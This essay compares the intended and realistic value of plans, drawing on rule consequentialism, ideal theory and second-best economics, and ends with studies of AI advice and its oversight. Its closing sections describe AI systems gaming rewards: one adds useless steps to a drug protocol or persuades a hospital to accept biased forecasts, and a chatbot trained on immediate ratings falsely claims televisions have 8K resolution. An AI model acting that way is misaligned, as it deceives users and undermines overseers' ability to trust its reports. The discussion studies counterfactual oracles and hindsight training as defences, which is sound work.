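Talking with Procrastinate about whether she will write the review may change the probability that she does, which the adviser has so far only tried to estimate. Suppose that she is 30% likely to write it if she accepts by email without thinking, but 60% likely if a friend first asks when she will do it and she names an afternoon. Accepting after that conversation is worth 6. The 30% figure is correct only if she accepts without the conversation, so a friend who relied on it and told her to decline would leave the student 2 points worse off on average than if she had the conversation and accepted.

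The adviser should therefore compare the things they could say, and estimate what the person would decide after hearing each one and how well they would carry it out. Encouragement can affect the decision and the follow-through differently. "You'll be brilliant at this" may make Procrastinate more likely to accept without making her any more likely to write. If she would otherwise have declined, and now accepts with a 30% chance of writing, the encouragement does harm. "Send me a page by Wednesday" may make her a little less likely to accept, but much more likely to write if she does.

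The intended value alone does badly on this test because it gives people a reason to start but no help with continuing. The realistic value alone may lead people to give up on plans that a little help would have made worthwhile. Conditional advice does better if the condition prompts people to prepare, as setting aside an afternoon does. Giving both values is useful when the adviser also explains why they differ. A patient who learns only that 30% of people stop a treatment can do little about it. If the adviser adds that most of them stop because of nausea in the first month, the patient can arrange to call the clinic if that happens.

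### Low expectations that fulfil themselves

Giving someone a pessimistic forecast can make it come true. Suppose Procrastinate is 50% likely to write the review, so accepting is worth 5 and she should accept. Her friend wrongly tells her, "You never finish anything," and she loses confidence. This lowers the probability to 30%, which makes the friend's forecast roughly right. Accepting is now worth 3, so she should decline.

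If Procrastinate declines, nobody finds out whether she would have written the review. The friend sees one more review that she didn't write and may become more confident that she never writes them. The doctor who overrules a machine's advice to take a biopsy has the same problem, because nobody learns what the biopsy would have shown.

Sometimes either of two forecasts would come true if an adviser gave it, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. Suppose Procrastinate becomes 20% likely to write if the friend puts her chances at 20%, and 70% likely if the friend puts them at 70%. The friend should say 70%, because accepting is then worth 7, whereas after a forecast of 20% the best Procrastinate could do is decline, which is worth 4. But the friend shouldn't exaggerate. If the friend says 95% and the true figure is still 70%, the forecast is false, and the friend's encouragement will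 have less effect once Procrastinate notices. In practice, an adviser will rarely know how much a forecast changes behaviour, and should prefer help, such as a deadline, whose effect doesn't depend on Procrastinate believing an optimistic number.

People can also have low expectations of themselves. In one case, Tony will beat his son this evening unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. Portmore adds that Tony would hit nobody if he decided now to change his ways, but that he has accepted that he will behave badly. Portmore objects that actualism supports Tony's reasoning that he should slap Valerie because he isn't going to change. The blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* replies that Tony's present options include refusing to accept his own bad behaviour. Under actualism, he should choose that option because it has the best result.

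The reply relies on the same idea as securitism, and it is convincing as long as the comparison includes everything Tony can do now. But Portmore is right that the reasoning is tempting. "That's just how I am" may accurately describe someone's record, or it may be a decision to stop trying, presented as a description. An adviser should ask what happened the last time the person made a serious attempt. If several serious attempts have failed, the low expectation is evidence, and the adviser should plan around it. If the person has never tried, the expectation shouldn't count against the more ambitious plan until they have considered what trying would involve.

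For most decisions by one person, the adviser should describe the result of following through, say how often people with a similar record do so, give the threshold, and end with a condition the person can check. The realistic value alone is enough when there is no time for discussion, as in the phone call with Sarah. The intended value alone is enough when someone has already shown that they follow through, or when they are choosing a goal and will decide later how to reach it.

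If the adviser and the advisee still disagree about the forecast, they can test it on a small task. Procrastinate could offer to comment on the student's two-page abstract by Friday, while a colleague stands ready to review the whole paper. The student loses very little if the comments don't arrive. If they do, both have some reason to raise their estimate of the chance that Procrastinate would complete a full review, though a page of comments is easier to write.

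## Choosing rules for people who will follow them imperfectly

Procrastinate's friend can look at her record before advising her, but a legislature or a professional body has to choose one rule for thousands of people. Some of them will reject the rule, and others will agree with it and still break it.

Moral philosophers who accept *rule consequentialism* face the same difficulty. According to this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks one of the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Under *act consequentialism*, whether an act is wrong depends on its own consequences, so breaking a promise is permissible whenever it would do even slightly more good than keeping it. Rule consequentialists want to avoid such results, but they have to say what "general acceptance" means, because a rule that works well if everyone accepts it may work badly if a tenth of the population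 doesn't.

### Complying with a rule and accepting it

Complying with a rule means doing what it requires, but accepting it involves more. *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (Smith 2010) summarises the philosopher Brad Hooker's account, in which people who accept a rule are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, resent others who break it, and think these reactions are justified. A person may accept a rule against lying but still lie under pressure, or reject the rule but always avoid lying for fear of getting caught.

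Early rule consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with the rules. Later ones mostly ask what would happen if people accepted them, partly because acceptance has effects of its own, such as reassuring people that their neighbours won't rob them. The burden of teaching the rules also matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), a complicated code does 5 more units of good than a simple one once people have accepted it, but teaching it takes away 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code. The simple code is therefore better by 1 unit overall.

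The change also helps answer the old objection that rule consequentialism ends up requiring the same acts as act consequentialism. According to the objection, "don't steal unless stealing would do more good" is a better rule than "don't steal", because people who complied with it perfectly would steal only when it helped, and every rule needs a similar exception. But people who accepted the rule with the exception would often convince themselves that the exception applied to them, and nobody could feel sure of keeping their property. The plain rule therefore probably has the higher realistic value, even though the rule with the exception has the higher intended value.

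### Acceptance by how many?

Suppose that a village can teach its children one of two rules. The *open rule* is to help anyone who asks. The *conditional rule* is to help anyone who asks, except people who refuse to help others. These invented figures give the value of each rule at three rates of acceptance, after subtracting the cost of teaching it:

| | 100% accept | 90% accept | 50% accept | Simple average | Weighted average |
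|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 63 |
| Conditional rule | 80 | 70 | 20 | 57 | 66 |

If everyone accepts the rule, nobody refuses to help, and the exception only makes people keep track of each other's behaviour. At 90% acceptance, a few freeloaders take up much of the helpers' time under the open rule, while the exception deters most of them. At 50% acceptance, so many people refuse to help that the exception no longer deters anyone, and it leaves half the village without help. The weighted average assumes a 10% chance of full acceptance, an 80% chance of 90% acceptance and a 10% chance of 50% acceptance.

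A theory that assumes *full acceptance* favors the open rule, by 100 to 80. But such a theory doesn't account for wrongdoers. If everyone accepted and obeyed the rules against theft and assault, rules about punishment would bring no benefit but would still take effort to teach, so the best code would leave them out.

Derek Parfit called a related problem the *ideal world objection*. If everyone complied with the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful, so a theory that judges rules by full compliance recommends pacifism even to people whose neighbours are under attack. Adding an exception for self-defence doesn't solve the problem. As Podgorski (2018) explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, "never use violence, unless someone else does first, in which case kill as many people as you can" does equally well under full compliance, because nobody would ever use violence first. Teemu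 Toppinen still defends judging rules by full acceptance, but most rule consequentialists have given it up.

Hooker uses a *fixed rate* of about 90%, at which the village should choose the conditional rule. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain this figure as a compromise. The rate should be close to 100% because moral rules are meant for everyone, but low enough that the code has to deal with people who reject the rules. They admit that these considerations don't require exactly 90%.

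Michael Ridge objects that choosing rules for a single acceptance rate, such as 90%, is arbitrary and can produce bad advice where the actual rate is different. He gives the example of moral preaching. If 90% of people already accept good rules, preaching is arrogant and the best code would forbid it, but it may be a necessary evil if only 60% accept them. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code already includes rules to do good for others and to prevent disasters, and that these would require preaching wherever it did enough good.

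That reply works for preaching, but it relies on general rules to make up for the more specific ones. Ridge's own *variable-rate* view averages a code's value over every rate from 0 to 100%. Averaging over just the three rates in the table favors the open rule, 70 to 57.

Averaging gives an unlikely acceptance rate as much weight as a likely one. Hooker and Fletcher describe one code worth 100 at each of three acceptance rates, and another worth 323 under full acceptance but −10 at the other two rates. The second has the higher average, 101 against 100, even if full acceptance will never happen. They also argue that Ridge's code would demand too much. It would probably include separate rules for different levels of acceptance, and if almost nobody else helped the poor, the few who accepted the code would have to make enormous sacrifices.

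Holly Smith considers a generation deciding what to teach its children. It can influence how many children accept a code, for example by teaching it more harshly, but winning over the last few may not be worth it. She therefore proposes an *optimum-rate* view, on which we find the acceptance rate at which each code does best, then choose the code with the highest peak. In one of her illustrations, a code that peaks at about 75% acceptance beats another that does better than it under full acceptance. In the village, the highest figure is 100, so the open rule is best on her view.

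However, the teachers might miss the peak. Tobia (2013), in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, imagines a code that does best at around 60% acceptance but worse than a steadier rival at nearly every other rate. He proposes calculating a code's realistic value by averaging its value across acceptance rates, weighted by the probability of each rate. With the probabilities assumed in the table, the conditional rule wins by 66 to 63. If the chance of 90% acceptance fell to 50% and the chance of 50% acceptance rose to 40%, the open rule would win by 60 to 51.

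Tobia's proposal is the best of the five for anyone who has to choose a rule. The others either ignore how likely each rate is or, in Hooker's case, do well only if the true rate is near 90%. Tobia's proposal also allows the probabilities to differ between codes. For example, if villagers resent helping freeloaders, the less favourable probabilities may apply to the open rule, giving it a score of 60, while the more favourable ones still apply to the conditional rule, giving it 66.

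Its main difficulty is finding the probabilities. Miller (2016), in *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, criticises all the proposals that stipulate acceptance rates. He would instead evaluate each code together with a method of teaching and enforcing it, and work out how many people would then accept it. Tobia (2018), in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, replies that a method doesn't guarantee a particular rate, and that a society may fail to use the method it chose. In one of his examples, the best pairing of code and method is worth 10, but society has only a 10% chance of ending up with that method. With any of the other three methods, the same code is worth just 2. Miller is right that the plan should include teaching and enforcement, but we still need probabilities for their results.

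### What the other people do

Smith concluded that two problems were fatal to all the versions she considered, including her own. One is that a code can have no definite value even if everyone follows it. Suppose that three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if at most one of them dumps its waste there. Burning the waste is safe but more expensive. The code is:

- If both other factories are dumping, dump.
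- If exactly one of them is dumping, burn.
- If neither is dumping, dump.

If all three factories dump, each is following the code, because the other two are dumping, and the river is polluted. If one dumps and two burn, all three are still following the code, but the river is healthy. Full compliance with the code can therefore lead to either outcome.

The other problem concerns the people who reject a code. Smith considers two people, one of whom accepts the code while the other rejects it, and compares two codes:

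| What the person who rejects the code does | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Follows self-interest | 160 | 175 |
| Follows the prevailing morality | 80 | 70 |

These totals include the harm from guilt and social disapproval. Which code is better depends on what the other person does, and Smith sees no principled way to decide what that would be. An acceptance rate also doesn't specify who rejects a rule. Podgorski points out that a rule requiring the richest 10% to give away half their income has very different effects depending on whether the 10% who reject it are the richest or the poorest.

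Yeo, in a reply to Smith with the same title, disputes that either problem is fatal. Both are certainly less serious for a rule-maker than for a philosopher looking for the foundation of morality. A regulator can find out how the three factories behave now and estimate the chance of each pattern, or avoid the problem by choosing one factory each year that may dump. A rule-maker can also investigate what people do instead of following a rule, just as an adviser has to find out what doctors do when they ignore a recommended treatment. A philosopher who wants one code for all societies can't rely on such local facts.

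### Judging acts by worlds unlike ours

Podgorski argues that changing the acceptance rate doesn't fix the real flaw in rule consequentialism. Every version judges what a person should do in the actual world by what would happen if other people behaved differently, which one person can't bring about.

His examples involve imaginary devices that he calls *utility landmines*. Suppose that one device would bring endless happiness if everyone did a jumping jack at noon every day, and that another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others don't. Even if most people don't, the full-acceptance theory implies that you should, because the rule requiring it would have wonderful results if everyone accepted it. If the first device needs only 90% of people, Hooker's theory has the same implication. If it works at any rate above 80%, so does Ridge's, because the enormous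 benefits at those rates dominate his average.

A rule to avoid disasters doesn't help, because Podgorski can stipulate that the happy device works only if people accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. The devices are absurd, but universal pacifism is a real practice with a similar structure. It has huge benefits if everyone joins in and can be disastrous if only some do. Rumbold's *The ideal worlds objection* (2024) lists Kantian and contractualist theories among those the problem threatens.

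Podgorski considers two replies. The first looks only at "normal" worlds, without such devices, but he finds this ad hoc because nobody ignores other machines when working out a rule's consequences. The second treats the best rules as giving people one reason among several. That could stop anyone from destroying the universe, but a device that will never go off could still determine the outcome of a close decision.

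Perl (2021) gives a more ambitious reply in *Solving the Ideal Worlds Problem*. Suppose a mob will hang five people unless the sheriff frames one innocent person, and nobody would find out about the framing. Act consequentialism seems to require framing the innocent person. Perl wants to explain why this is wrong without appealing to imaginary societies. He judges each rule only by the good and bad results *actually* caused by the acts it classes as right. Fair trials sustain public trust in the courts, so a rule requiring them gets credit for that trust. A rule permitting secret framings gets credit only for the lives they save, which Perl takes to be worth less than that trust.

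This removes the influence of devices that never go off, but those that do can still change what is right. If a gremlin really punished everyone who rejected the morality of Roman slave-owners, Perl's theory could count that morality as correct. In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl answers that such objections assume people can tell how basic moral truths would change if the world were different, an assumption rule consequentialists already have reason to deny. Even if he is right, his theory is little help in choosing between two untried rules, since neither has produced any results yet. Suikkanen (2024) proposes a different solution, a hybrid of act and rule consequentialism.

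The objection is convincing against theories about what one person should do, but much weaker when applied to a legislature. A driver can't make everyone else accept a new traffic rule, but a legislature can enact the rule, teach it and fine people who break it, so its decision can lead to widespread acceptance. It still shouldn't choose a rule for the effects it would have at a level of acceptance the legislature has no hope of reaching. Podgorski himself exempts theories that assess institutions rather than individual acts, provided they don't infer that individuals may behave as if the ideal institutions already existed.

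### Moral theories that people misapply

In *Making Morality Work* (2018), Smith asks whether a moral theory has to be usable by people who are mistaken or uncertain about the facts. Suppose two nurses try to follow the principle "give the patient whatever treatment is best". One wrongly believes that a patient can safely take penicillin, and gives it. The other doesn't know whether the patient is allergic and can't work out what the principle requires. In Smith's terms, the first nurse can use the principle in the *core* sense, because it leads to a decision, but not in the *extended* sense, because that decision isn't what the principle requires. The second nurse can't use it in either sense.

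Smith compares three responses. An *austere* theorist says the principle may be correct even if nobody can use it. A *pragmatic* theorist changes the principle until people can use it. To deal with uncertainty, Smith proposes a *hybrid* that keeps the principle as the account of what is right and adds simpler rules for deciding what to do, such as "if you don't know about allergies, check before giving penicillin".

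The pragmatic response has a serious drawback because people make different mistakes. A principle adjusted to correct the nurse who trusts penicillin too much would mislead another who trusts it too little. It would also be odd to conclude that harming a patient was right because nurses often get this wrong. The austere response avoids these problems but gives the second nurse no guidance.

Most act consequentialists accept something like the hybrid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they almost never recommend calculating the consequences of each act, because people often lack the information, make errors that favour themselves, and lose trust in one another if everyone decides case by case. They recommend following ordinary rules such as "keep your promises", but hold that consequences determine which acts are right. How well people can apply a principle is essential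 to deciding which rules to teach, though it is poor evidence of whether the principle is true.

### Ideal institutions and real ones

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls looked for principles of justice for a society in which everyone acts justly and does their part in maintaining just institutions. He called this assumption *strict compliance* and left punishment, civil disobedience and just war mostly to *partial compliance* theory. He recognised that these problems are more urgent, but thought that only ideal theory, which assumes strict compliance, could provide a systematic understanding of them. In later work he described the ideal as a long-term goal that reformers should work toward step by step.

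Rawls let the choice of principles depend on general facts of psychology and economics, and he rejected principles that people could not be expected to live by. His assumption that everyone will comply is easier to defend than the corresponding one in rule consequentialism, because he was describing a just society rather than telling individuals to act as if they already lived in one.

Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare two imperfect societies without describing a perfectly just one, just as we can compare the heights of two smaller mountains without knowing about Everest. John Simmons replied that a reformer who wants to reach the highest peak also has to know which path leads there. Suppose that one reform brings a benefit of 5 but blocks further progress, while another brings only 3 but has a probability $p$ of leading to a later reform worth 10 more.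 The second is better if $3 + 10p > 5$, which means $p$ must be above 20%. Simmons is right that the goal matters, but the reformer also needs a realistic estimate of $p$.

The economist Harold Demsetz criticized a different use of ideals in "Information and Efficiency" (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in research, and that government or some other body that doesn't seek profit should therefore pay for it. Demsetz called this a *nirvana approach*, because it compares a real market with an ideal outcome and infers that another institution would do better. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. One of the errors he listed was the assumption that "people could be different".

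A market may fund too little research while a government agency funds the wrong research, so the market's shortfall alone doesn't show which is better. Demsetz's criticism applies equally to people who compare the worst government agencies with textbook markets. A realistic comparison may well favour reform, so the criticism doesn't prove that existing arrangements are the best available. Ideals are still useful, because measuring how far an institution falls short of them can show where to look for improvements.

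Moving partway towards an ideal can also be harmful. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Suppose that a monopoly sells a product that costs 2 per unit to make and causes 4 per unit of pollution damage. Buyers value the first units at about 10 each and later ones at less, so that the price at which $Q$ units sell is $10 - Q$. The net benefit to society is

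$$W(Q) = 10Q - \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2 - 6Q = 4Q - \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2$$

which is highest when $Q$ is 4. In the ideal economy, firms compete and pay for their pollution. The table gives the net benefit with and without each condition, and the number of units sold:

| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 8 (4 units) | 6 (2 units) |
| Competition | 0 (8 units) | 8 (4 units) |

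The monopoly restricts output to keep its price high, which happens to offset the missing tax exactly. Introducing only competition doubles the pollution and eliminates the net benefit. Introducing only the tax also makes things worse, because the monopoly then produces too little. If the government can't tax pollution, it should leave this monopoly alone, even though competition is part of the ideal.

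A legislature can make the same mistake by designing a code for strict compliance. A perfectly law-abiding society wouldn't need prisons or locks, but removing them from a society that still has thieves would make it less safe. Similarly, in the five-state example, prescribing the new treatment more often is harmful unless doctors also learn to manage it.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't imply that partial reforms usually fail, and it doesn't show which way to depart from the ideal. In the pollution example, if each unit caused damage of only 1, introducing competition without a tax would raise the net benefit from 20 to 24, because the monopoly's restriction of output would do more harm than the extra pollution. A rule-maker has to work out how the missing condition affects the value of the others. Where the conditions don't affect each other, improving one still helps.

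## Judging plans and advice that come from AI systems

It is easier to check whether an AI system gives a good answer than to find out what people do with it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) cites survey evidence that one in six American adults consults an AI chatbot about health at least once a month. The large language models behind these chatbots get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Such a score is close to an intended value, because the exam question contains all the relevant facts and the examiner marks exactly what the model answers.

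### Medical advice that people have to use

Bean and colleagues compared models working alone with members of the public using the same models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

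| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

If the plan is "describe your symptoms to the model and do what it recommends", its execution loss is at least 60 points for naming a condition and 12 for choosing what to do. People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using models succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. This is a ranking reversal, because the models working alone did far better than the control group at naming a condition, while people using them did worse.

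GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 in choosing what to do, but the people using either model did about as well as the control group. A buyer who chose between the models by their scores alone would therefore have gained little.

The models mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, which lowered the rate to below 34.5%.

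To find the causes, the researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the data, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

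The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, so it would be unfair to say that participants simply ignored good advice. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. Much of this execution loss therefore comes from the design of the plan, and a model that asked better questions and committed to one recommendation might reduce it.

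The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might take more care, or might panic. The models are also old, since the experiment ran between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains in newer models will help real users or only widen the gap.

Several tests of newer models do not include people using them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares three more recent models on questions that patients ask about breathing problems. Such tests can show whether the intended value has risen, but the results depend on how researchers word the questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model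 capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored about six points higher on messages written the way a patient would write than on exam-style prompts.

In a newer experiment that does include users, 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. Doctors know which details to give a model and can check its answer, so this isn't evidence that the public would benefit too.

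### Research ideas before and after somebody carries them out

A second experiment mostly shows something other than this kind of loss, although its results look similar. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from an AI system above ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of those ideas for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. The ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, were all about ways of prompting language models. The organisers assigned each researcher an idea at random from the topics that researcher preferred, without saying where it came from. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. The results were scored by 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas.

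| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind. Their final deficit could easily be chance, since the difference in effectiveness has a *p*-value of 0.27 when each idea gets one average score. The difference becomes significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. They lost 1.88 points for effectiveness, while human ideas lost 0.05, with a *p*-value of 0.003 for the difference. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes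 much of the variation in quality between ideas. It is safe to conclude that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

This drop arose mainly because the first reviewers misjudged the intended value, $V(e^*)$. It was not execution loss, since the study's rules kept execution close to the plan. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change. Reviewers gave AI and human ideas almost the same score for faithfulness (6.42 and 6.48) and the same score for code quality. One of the first reviewers had written that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements", but the experiments often didn't show them.

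A small part of the drop may come from how the ideas were carried out. Six of the AI ideas called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. People who follow a plan that needs an expensive panel are likely to cut the panel. But the scores of AI ideas still dropped significantly more than those of human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out.

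Ordinary researchers are also free to improve an idea as they work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because results and new reading lead the researchers to revise it. The realistic value of a research idea could therefore be higher than its intended value. Forbidding such revisions made the study's comparison of the original ideas fair, but it also meant the study couldn't measure whether revision adds value.

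The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. Judging ideas from their text may remain difficult with newer models, though. Li and Chen gave a judge 26 pairs of texts, each with an idea its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up related work didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge couldn't have identified which ones from the text. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found that nine newer models proposed connecting separate lines of work in 47% to 64% of their ideas, compared with 12% for human ideas. This shows that the models propose different kinds of ideas, but someone would have to carry the ideas out to learn whether they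 also differ in quality.

### Which value an overseer should reward

An overseer who trains an AI system, or chooses between several, has to score the proposed plans. The score acts as an incentive because training makes high-scoring plans more common. One argument against scoring by intended value is that it favours brittle plans and lets the people who carry them out be blamed for the AI's failures. Scoring by realistic value, however, requires predictions of human behaviour that are hard to check, and it may favour plans that leave people little discretion.

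Suppose a hospital asks an AI for ways to prevent errors in giving a dangerous drug, and the AI can propose any of three plans. The *protocol* has 34 steps. It would prevent 100 errors a year if nurses completed every step for every dose, but only 20 if they missed at least one step every time. The *checklist* has five steps and otherwise relies on the nurses' judgement. It would prevent 80 errors if they always completed it and 20 if they never did. The *cabinet* is a locked machine that dispenses a standard dose nobody can change, and it prevents 76 errors whatever the nurses do. If nurses carry out each step 98% of the time, independently of the others, they complete the protocol for about 50% of doses ($0.98^{34}$) and the checklist for about 90% ($0.98^5$). These numbers are invented.

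| Errors prevented per year | Intended value | Realistic value | Realistic value, counting unusual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Checklist | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Cabinet | 76 | 76 | 70 |

The last column accounts for patients who need an unusual dose. Nurses using the protocol or the checklist would notice these patients, but the cabinet would cause six errors a year that the hospital left out of its forecast.

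If the hospital rewards an AI for intended value, the AI will propose the protocol, which is the worst of the three in practice. The argument about blame also holds. Nurses miss a step for half of all doses under the protocol, so an investigator will find a missed step after most errors. If the hospital excuses the plan when that happens, the AI can raise its score by adding steps that help nobody. With 68 steps, nurses would miss at least one for about three quarters of doses, and the hospital would have a reason to excuse the plan after almost every error.

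Rewarding realistic value leads the AI to propose the cabinet, so the worry about discretion is also justified here. The cabinet wins by 2 points only because the forecast left out the patients for whom discretion matters. As a result, the hospital has 4 more errors a year than it would with the checklist, but rewarding intended value would lead to 14 more. The cabinet would be worse than the protocol only if it caused more than 16 unforeseen errors a year. The hospital can also correct the bias by giving a few extra points to any plan that lets nurses override it, to account for cases nobody has thought of.

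The objection about predictions is the most serious one if the AI supplies them. The protocol works better than the cabinet whenever nurses complete it for more than 70% of doses, so an AI biased toward the protocol could get it adopted just by persuading the hospital that the figure was 75%. For everyday behaviour, the hospital can easily check the figure. Watching 100 doses would give an estimate accurate to within about 10 points, which is enough to tell 50% from 75%. The hospital can't check what nurses would do in an emergency that happens once in ten years, so the AI's prediction of that deserves little weight.

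In this example, the overseer should reward realistic value, using measurements of behaviour that the AI doesn't control. The hospital can't try out every proposal, so it's still unclear where the forecasts for new plans should come from.

### An oracle that predicts a world where nobody reads its answer

An AI that forecasts human behaviour can also change it, because people may act on the forecasts. If the AI is rewarded for accuracy, it may learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design that removes this incentive for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

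On each question there is a small chance of an *erasure*. If one happens, the answer goes to an automatic system, which waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer's accuracy. If no erasure happens, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it predicted. Write $F$ for the quantity it has to predict, $o$ for its answer, and $I_E$ for a variable that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

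$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to an honest estimate. An example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle earns the most by answering with the average value of $F$ in cases where an erasure happens, so it has nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits rise when investors see a good forecast. A company that would earn $x$ with no published forecast earns $0.7x + 0.6p$ if the oracle publishes the forecast $p$. For a company with $x = 6$, the oracle learned to answer 6. If investors read that answer, the company earned 7.8, so the forecast was accurate only if investors didn't see it. To come true after publication, a forecast would have to satisfy $p = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6p$, which gives $p = 10.5$.

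This is why the oracle can't directly say how its readers would carry out a plan. If the hospital asks it to write the best procedure for giving the drug, no nurse reads the procedure when an erasure happens, so there is no result to score. An oracle that only forecasts a plan's results has a similar problem if the hospital adopts the plan only after reading the forecast. After an erasure, the hospital would carry on as before, and the oracle would learn to predict what happens without the plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure happens.

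The hospital can avoid this problem by separating the plan from the forecast. Someone other than the oracle writes the checklist, the hospital commits to trying it after any erasure, and the oracle predicts how many errors it will prevent. The nurses read the checklist but not the forecast, so the oracle estimates the checklist's realistic value among people who haven't heard the prediction. If the hospital then tells the nurses that they will probably skip the checklist for one dose in ten, they may behave differently. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong suggests comparing an oracle's predictions for the world with an erasure and the world without one. A large gap, such as between 6 and 10.5, is a warning that the forecast would change what happens.

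The design is also slow because the oracle learns only from erasures. If each erasure takes a year-long trial on a ward, a hospital will never collect enough to train an oracle from scratch, though a few could show whether an existing forecaster is any good.

For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a different arrangement, in which an oracle picks one project from a list, a funder pays for that project and a randomly chosen one, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice does. People do read this oracle's answer, so the proposal limits it to a short list of answers known to be safe. This rewards realistic value, since real researchers carry out both projects, and the random project gives the funder a baseline. Every comparison would be expensive if each project took roughly 100 hours, as in the study by Si and colleagues.

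### Training on simulated consequences

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more common. The people usually give their ratings straight after the conversation, before they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising people's expectations. Write $U(s)$ for how well a user can expect to do, given their later decisions, if the true state of the world is $s$. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

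$$\text{foresight value} = \mathrm{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathrm{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s)\right]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $w$ is what a separate simulation of the world implies. The chatbot can change $b$ by what it says, but it can't change $w$.

In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A second model works out whether the product meets the user's needs, and the simulated user gives a rating only after that. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings answered truthfully.

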